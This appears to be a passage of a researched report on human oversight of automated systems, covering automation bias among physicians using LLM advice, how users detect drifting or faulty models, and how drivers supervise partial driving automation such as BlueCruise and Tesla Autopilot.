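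*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the next trial, in which researchers inserted serious errors into three of six ChatGPT recommendations for half of the 44 physicians. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose whether to consult the recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

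Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That difference is averaged over six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Twenty hours of training therefore did not prevent the drop. It may have made the drop smaller, but the trial again had no untrained group for comparison.

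Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The sequence was unusually deceptive, but users could also come to trust real software on easy cases before they use it on hard ones.

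The third Lahore trial tested a nudge, a prompt that steers attention without restricting choice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average assessment of three other language models.

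Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), one of the more promising results for an on-screen warning. The effect is plausible because the coloured light showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, which a general reminder that AI makes mistakes cannot do.

The trial may overstate how well the light would work in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, so three other models had a good chance of detecting them. When errors arise naturally, language models trained on similar text may make the same ones, and a green light would then make a wrong answer more convincing. The physicians also saw the benchmark figure and the coloured light together, so the trial does not show whether they needed both.

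### People with AI against the better of the two

Advice that improves decisions overall can still make some of them worse. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led residents to correct their diagnosis for 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one for 1.5%. Missed fractures fell from 129 to 100. This is a clear improvement for a hospital whose residents would otherwise read the X-rays alone.

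Researchers often set a higher standard, requiring a person with AI to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

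People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). The losses occurred in decisions between fixed options, such as diagnoses. Neither displaying confidence nor adding explanations made a significant difference.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for different tasks:

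| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Participants who knew birds could probably tell when the AI had made a mistake. Participants judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a problem for any rule that relies on people to review a model that outperforms them.

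Newer evidence on generative AI again shows a loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so the losses might have been limited to older systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) then used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the comparison. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

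Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included how the AI performed on its own, and those experiments may not be typical. The researchers also checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and a larger gain could come from people following a good model more often.

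People working with AI can also do more than accept or reject its answers. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people's performance rose by 16 percentage points with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and by 24 with GPT-4o. The paper links success to actively asking for information and checking for errors, rather than adopting whatever the model produces.

A hospital can't decide from these averages whether to remove its physicians. It would have to compare the physicians and the model on its own patients, and the result could change if the model drifted. Another option is to divide the work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is also exploratory. A physician might examine the patient and record what she finds while the model estimates the risk, so that she contributes information the model lacks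 instead of guessing when to overrule it.

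## How users notice, or miss, a model going wrong

However a hospital divides the work between physicians and a model, someone has to notice if the model gets worse. A physician can do this from her own experience only if she learns what happened to her patients, connects each outcome with what the model showed at the time, and sees enough cases to tell a real change from bad luck.

### Outcomes the user never sees

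The person who makes a decision often doesn't see its outcome. For example, an emergency physician may admit a patient to a ward, where a colleague settles the diagnosis days later. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, clinicians reported that they often got no feedback on a diagnosis unless the patient came back, and that they looked up other patients' charts out of curiosity or worry. A physician who hears mainly about patients who return will learn about some missed cases but very little about false alarms.

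Some outcomes never happen because the decision prevented them. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If the physician treats all 100 and the treatment prevents two thirds of the deteriorations, she will see only ten patients deteriorate. The alerts will appear to be right 10% of the time, although the true figure is 30%. If the treatment always worked, she could not tell a good model from a useless one by watching who deteriorated.

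Lenders have a similar problem with refused loans. A bank will eventually see extra defaults if its credit model starts to underrate risk. But if the model starts to overrate the risk of bakeries, the bank will turn away good customers and never find out, because it can't see whether they would have repaid. This is selective feedback, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

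An error in a British heart-risk calculator may have lasted seven years under these conditions. The calculator's model, QRISK2, had done well in Van Calster and colleagues' comparison, and the fault was in the software around it. In April 2016 TPP, which supplies the SystmOne records system to general practices, found that its version of the calculator mistranslated some codes when it filled in data from patients' records. In *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to GPs, Geddes said that scores since 2009 may have been wrong. Digital Health reported that up to 270,000 patients were affected (*QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*). The UK's medical device regulator, MHRA (2016), said that scores could have been too high or too low but that the overall risk to patients was low.

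A GP had little chance of noticing the fault from patients' outcomes. The score predicts heart disease and strokes over ten years, the typical error was small, and many patients with high scores took statins, which lowered their risk. Typing an affected patient's details in by hand gave the correct score, so she could have found the fault by comparing that score with the original, but she had no particular reason to try.

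Some patients' correct scores can no longer be recovered. These patients had started statins after scoring above 10%, the threshold for offering treatment, but the repaired calculator put them below it. The statins had lowered their cholesterol, so the new score could not show whether they had needed the drug. The letter advised GPs to tell these patients that nobody knew their correct "untreated" score, and to let them choose between continuing the statins and stopping for a trial period.

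### Alerts that fail to appear

A missing alert gives the user nothing to follow up. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that faults in the software behind clinical alerts and reminders often lasted for long periods, and that alerts that failed to appear were especially hard to detect. Common causes included software upgrades, changed codes and staff accidentally disabling or editing a rule. The researchers identified four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the first by chance during a demonstration, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, cites a survey in which 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one such malfunction.

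A user can detect some of these faults by counting alerts, without knowing any outcomes. If a physician normally gets one alert a week, three weeks without any would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so she would have reason to suspect a complete failure fairly quickly. If a fault suppresses only half of her alerts, she would have to count for about 20 weeks to have a good chance of detecting it. She also needs to know how many alerts to expect, which changes with her patients. The Michigan nurses who noticed the surge of sepsis alerts in spring 2020 had a much easier task because an increase in alerts, unlike a decrease, interrupts people.

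### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose 30% of a model's alerts were right when the hospital tested it, and drift has since cut this to 15%. The physician wants a rule that would raise a false suspicion no more than 5% of the time if nothing had changed, and would detect the fall 80% of the time if it had happened. With p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one, the number of alerts with known outcomes that she needs is roughly

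n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

which comes to about 50. The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Alerts with known outcomes | Suspicious result | Chance if 30% are still right | Chance if only 15% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None right | 3% | 20% |
| 25 | 3 or fewer right | 3% | 47% |
| 50 | 9 or fewer right | 4% | 79% |

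Ten alerts with none correct are only weak evidence that a model has become less accurate. Even if its accuracy had halved, a user would still see at least one correct alert in four out of five runs of ten.

If she gets one alert a week and learns the outcome of half of them, 50 known outcomes take 100 weeks, or about two years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes she keeps a written tally and starts it on the day the model changes. If half of her 50 alerts came from before the change, she would expect about 11 to be right, above the cut-off of nine. Twenty physicians who pooled their outcomes could reach 50 in five weeks, which is one argument for central monitoring.

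The size of the fall matters even more than the number of alerts. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would take about 500 known outcomes, or 19 years at the same pace, while detecting a fall from 80% to 20% would take about four outcomes.

People can be slow to adjust even when the quality of an AI's advice falls sharply. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which participants made 30 chess decisions with an AI's advice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th decision. The share of good final moves fell from 70% in the ten decisions before the change to 21% in the next five, then recovered to 33% in the last five. The moves that participants chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable fall, so the decline came from following the advice. By the end, only 4 of the 48 participants whom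 Liu could assess individually had recovered to at least 90% of their earlier level.

### Learning with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested whether people need to see outcomes to learn. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got an AI's advice on five of them. The advice was either a one-line hint or a conversation with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to be persuasive. The AI was right about all the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for the others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95% sure of. The researchers chose at random which students would learn the right answer after each question.

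| Share who gave up their correct answer | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students with feedback learned a lot about the AI's reliability from only four questions. Students without it were about as likely to follow an AI that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. Feedback also had a drawback, because students who had seen the AI get four answers right were the easiest to mislead on the fifth. Users are in the same position when a model has just begun to fail after a long good record.

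Feedback also worked less well when people were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and the AI still persuaded 61% of those who had just seen it get four answers wrong. Physicians and loan officers presumably know their subjects better than these students did, and most clinical models don't present arguments. But users tend to consult a model when they are unsure, which is when seeing the AI's errors protected the students least.

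Most studies of people working with AI give participants no feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants the outcomes. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

A lack of feedback might partly explain why explanations have had disappointing results. In experiments that gave explanations without feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range includes zero. People who learn the outcomes can find out which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. However, none of the studies varied feedback while holding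 everything else constant, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways.

### A failing model for heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated an AI model that breaks down during use. The 48 participants (30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students) each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with two visualisations of each sound, and classified every recording as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 89%.

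Schlicker and colleagues set the AI's answers by hand so that they were right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to classify the recording themselves, then saw the answer and could change their minds, a form of cognitive forcing.

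Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The second group's accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not decline significantly, so harder recordings or tiredness are unlikely to explain the drop. From the second block on, participants did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so 58% accuracy means participants overrode the AI on 58% of those recordings. Yet only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it getting worse. Many participants therefore rejected wrong answers one at a time without concluding that the model was broken.

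The physicians had no correct answers to learn from, but they could have counted how often they disagreed with the AI. A physician who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three of the first ten recordings, four of the next ten, five of the third ten and eight of the last ten. If the AI were 96% accurate, the chance of eight disagreements in ten would be less than 1 in 1,000.

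A single disagreement points the other way. If the same physician believes the 96% figure, then each time she and the AI disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

0.96 × 0.20 / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86.

She is right to doubt herself in any one case, and her only mistake is that she never considers the cases together. The participants' ratings fit this pattern. In the group that judged first, confidence in their own initial classifications fell sooner than trust in the AI, even though those classifications had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to question their own judgment instead of the machine's.

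Making their own judgment first did not help participants. In the last block, those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study was small and this is only one block, but the result does not support the idea that an independent first judgment is enough for users to notice that a model is failing.

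The experiment differs from hospital practice in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and more than a third were students, although experience made no difference to the results. The decline was faster and more complete than most real failures, which should have made it easier to notice. Real clinicians also face fatigue and time pressure. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last one, so Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the AI's wrong answers on the final result from the effect of the confusing display.

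### Evidence that contradicts the label

Physicians may fail to learn from outcomes even when they see every one right away. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians recruited online to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

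In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20), but the average ratings were 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

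The physicians' own choices made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, the expected results were roughly as follows.

| AI's label | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 19 of 27 | 1 of 3 | 20 of 30 |
| Low sensitivity | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 | 15 of 30 |

About 70% of treated patients recovered under either label, so the AI had not sorted the patients well. Someone who compared only the last column would conclude that it had. She would have to compare the treated patients in the two groups to notice the mistake. In a real clinic, patients in the "low" group would also have missed a drug that worked for them.

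In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47. The ratings for the "high" group are close to 70 in both experiments, so some physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. They also had little evidence of how often untreated patients recovered, because a physician who treated 78% of the 30 patients in that group saw only six or seven go untreated.

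Students in Jones and colleagues' experiment learned from four outcomes, while these physicians did not learn from 60. A likely reason is that the students saw directly whether each piece of advice was right. A patient's recovery doesn't show whether a label of "highly sensitive" was right; only a comparison between groups can. Most clinical outcomes have the same limitation.

Vinas and colleagues caution that the task was artificial. The physicians had no medical history to consult, and nobody told them whether the AI was validated or experimental, so they may reasonably have assumed that someone had tested it. Physicians also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, usually because the classifications are based on far more patients than one doctor sees. In the first experiment, participants' attitudes towards AI had no significant effect on how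 they used the drug.

### Call workers who corrected wrong scores

In at least one workplace, people compensated for a faulty model. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from county records on the family. A software fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so some of the scores they saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the workers should have seen, using data up to the end of 2017.

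Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because once a social worker had visited, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. The software labelled the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label and a smaller share, but still a majority (57%), of those that carried it by mistake. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

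They achieved this while still taking the tool into account. They investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory before it arrived, and 71% afterwards. There is no sign that they had realised the software was faulty, but they were able to check cases against evidence that the fault had not affected. They had heard the caller describe the child's situation, and they could open the county's data system, which still held the correct family history when the score had been calculated from zeros. Schlicker and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had only the recording that the AI was supposedly judging.

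The workers' task may also have helped. A score of 12 describes one kind of risk and leaves the decision open, whereas a physician whose AI displays "normal" has already been given an answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention that workers had time to look at the records. The screen showed no explanation of the score, and the researchers are unsure whether one would have helped. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or workers might have relied on it instead of opening the original records.

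The study examined workers' past decisions, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. Experience may have been one, because the workers had learned to read the county's records before they had scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

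## Drivers supervising partial automation

The call workers in Allegheny County had time to open a family's records before they decided, but a driver supervising a partially automated car has to gather evidence by watching the road while the car is moving.

Ford's BlueCruise is an example of partial driving automation. Regulators use a scale from SAE International, an engineering body, that classes such systems as Level 2. Systems at higher levels monitor the road in place of the driver, but only within set limits, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

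| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Watching for hazards | Driver | System | System |
| When the person must act | At any moment, possibly with no warning | When the system asks | Never, within its limits |

A driver using a Level 2 system has to notice both the hazard and the system's failure to respond to it. Product names can obscure this. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system, and BlueCruise is too, even when it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

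### What the dashboard shows

The NTSB describes the display in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model involved in both BlueCruise crashes it investigated. One icon means the system is on and the driver must hold the wheel, and another means she may let go. A warning appears if she looks away from the road for five seconds or, in hands-on mode, lets go of the wheel for 15 seconds. A separate system shows a warning and sounds a chime when it detects a collision hazard ahead.

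Some cars, including Teslas, also display the vehicles and lane lines they have detected. A driver could check this display against the road, and a stopped lorry missing from it would be a clear sign of trouble. But she has to look away from the road to do this.

The display omits most of what the driver would need to check the model. BlueCruise's software assigns a confidence level to its detection of a vehicle ahead, and the car can store this for investigators after a crash, but the driver doesn't see it. She also isn't shown how often the system fails on the kind of road she is using. The hands-free icon appears only on highways that Ford has approved, but the approval criteria the NTSB lists concern mapping, lane width, bends and access ramps. Hands-free driving was available on the stretch of Interstate 10 in San Antonio where one of the crashes happened, although 68 crashes had occurred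 on about 1,300 feet of that road in five years.

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. The owner's manual does not mention this, which is its most serious omission. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind, which is a defensible trade-off. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, might still stop the car, though Ford said it would not expect this at highway speed in conditions like those of the two crashes.

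Drivers are unlikely to discover this limit for themselves. In ordinary traffic, the sensors detect the car ahead while it is still moving, and the system brakes as that car slows to a stop. A driver may see this hundreds of times and reasonably conclude that the system brakes for stopped cars.

### 10,000 miles without a failure

Suppose a driver has used a system for 10,000 miles and never seen it fail. If each mile carries the same independent chance p of a failure, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with her record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

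(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Miles without a failure | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in 330 miles |
| 10,000 | One in 3,300 miles |
| 100,000 | One in 33,000 miles |
| 1,500,000 | One in 500,000 miles |

If the system fails once every 3,300 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would face three or four failures a year. US drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. To show that the system fails less often than that, she would need to drive for 125 years without a failure. Many failures would not cause a crash, especially if she was watching, but she can't conclude from her own record that it is safe to stop watching.

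The Ford in San Antonio had 11,970 miles on its odometer. Even if its driver had used BlueCruise for all of them without a failure, the true failure rate could still have been one in 4,000 miles.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has endorsed ending reminders to hold the wheel after almost exactly this much experience. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reported that Musk agreed with a Twitter user who thought drivers with over 10,000 miles of Full Self-Driving should no longer get them. Such drivers may use the system more skilfully, but they still have little evidence about rare failures.

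Counting miles also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because failures cluster in particular situations. If she approached a stationary vehicle in her lane at highway speed only twice in those 10,000 miles, and the system handled both, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 78%. If she has never met one, she can't tell from experience how the system would handle it.

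A software update can also make earlier miles driven with the system less relevant. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved a new cap on how far Tesla's system may exceed speed limits in Europe. In a 50 km/h zone, the maximum falls from 75 km/h to 55. An owner could notice this change, which is probably for the better, but she would have much more trouble noticing a change in how well the software recognises cyclists at dusk.

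### Vigilance and takeover time

A reliable system is also harder to supervise. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. Part of the effect may come from how they chose to divide their attention between this and their other tasks, but drivers also have other things to look at.

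Drivers supervising partial automation can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had drivers supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for about 30 minutes. At the end, the system did not respond to a stationary car or a large bag in the car's path. Of 76 drivers in the relevant conditions, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. These drivers seem to have seen the obstacle and expected the car to avoid it.

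Drivers need time to take over even after a clear request. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. People react faster in emergencies, but a Level 2 driver may get no request, so she also needs time to realise that something is wrong.

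The Ford in San Antonio was travelling at 74.7 mph, or 33 metres per second. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked firmly on a dry road would have needed about 130 metres to stop. At that speed, the car covered 167 metres in five seconds, which is how long BlueCruise let a driver look away before the first warning.

Many drivers also misunderstand what their systems can do. In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, asked about 2,000 drivers about five systems, identifying each only by name. Nearly half (48%) thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. Regular users can be overconfident too. In the institute's 2022 survey of about 600 of them, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were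 comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, as did 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and ProPILOT Assist did not, so a system's design may influence these beliefs as much as its marketing does.

### Driver monitoring and the IIHS ratings

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. In the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes. The NTSB reconstructed the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash from its data:

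| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver had been following directions to a charging station. Even a brief glance at the road reset the five-second timer, so the software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until impact. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, during which he received two warnings. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

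In the Philadelphia crash a week later, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds, but she was probably looking at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. When investigators reproduced her position in another Mach-E, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the windscreen.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports how well 14 systems guard against such inattention and misuse. Engineers covered the camera, looked down and held a phone-sized foam block in both hands, then timed each system's response. They also checked whether drivers could use the automation with seat belts undone or emergency braking switched off. One system earned an overall rating of acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The table gives some of the results.

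| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
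| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |

BlueCruise did better than most at monitoring drivers and reminding them to pay attention, so its poor overall rating does not explain the crashes. Its reminders, though rated well, did not help a driver who kept resetting the timer. The NTSB wants Ford to add up short glances over a longer period, as Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already requires for its top ratings.

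The IIHS ratings measure safeguards, not how often a system fails or crashes. They also apply only to the models and software tested. The Tesla versions, for instance, predate a December 2023 recall that changed the company's warnings. A buyer can still learn more about supervision from these ratings than from the dashboard.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if the car made a mistake.

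The NTSB's 2019 investigation found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and with each change it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had programmed its own system to wait one second before braking hard, to reduce false alarms. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

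Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

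Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Critics see her as an example of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that she only partly controlled. She did neglect the one task that Uber paid her to do, which required no knowledge of the software. But she could not have known from her seat that the car would lose track of a person it had already detected.

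### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee was a private owner, unlike Vasquez, who was a paid test operator. On 25 April 2019 he was driving his Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

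Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. He was speeding, and his foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads the company had not designed it for. McGee testified that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The split suggests that jurors accepted much of Tesla's account of McGee's conduct but still thought the company should have expected drivers to behave as he did.

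The trial court let the award stand, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), which cited Electrek. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say Florida law requires. Based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, that limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. They also argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation.

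### What manufacturers say

Manufacturers reply that they tell drivers to stay attentive. Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." After the NTSB published its findings, Ford pointed out that one of the two drivers had been drunk, Reuters reporter David Shepardson wrote. She was also driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and no description of the system's failure rate would have made her a safe supervisor.

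The reply works less well for sober drivers. Victor and colleagues' participants crashed despite instructions and reminders, and drivers told only to watch the road do not learn that, at 75 mph, the car may fail to brake for a stopped vehicle. The NTSB also faulted design choices that no warning to the driver would fix. For example, Ford allowed hands-free driving in roadworks with reduced speed limits, and drivers could set its speed-limiting feature as much as 20 mph above the limit.

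Tesla reported one crash per 7.63 million miles with Autopilot on in the first quarter of 2024, and one per 955,000 miles without it. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so the comparison doesn't show that Autopilot prevented crashes.

IIHS compared insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found little evidence that it prevents crashes. The claims data do not show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, so low-speed collisions could hide a benefit on highways.

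More recently, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from the Dutch regulator RDW, reports that by June 2026 nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system fitted, without any relevant incidents. By the rule of three, the rate of such incidents is below one per 8 million kilometres, with 95% confidence. One driver could learn far less from her own 600 or so kilometres. The total distance is too short to show much about deaths, because at the average US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving over 24 million kilometres would produce about 0.2 deaths. RDW also does not define a relevant incident, and a letter to ministers from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) reports that Dutch drivers have filmed the system crossing solid lane lines.

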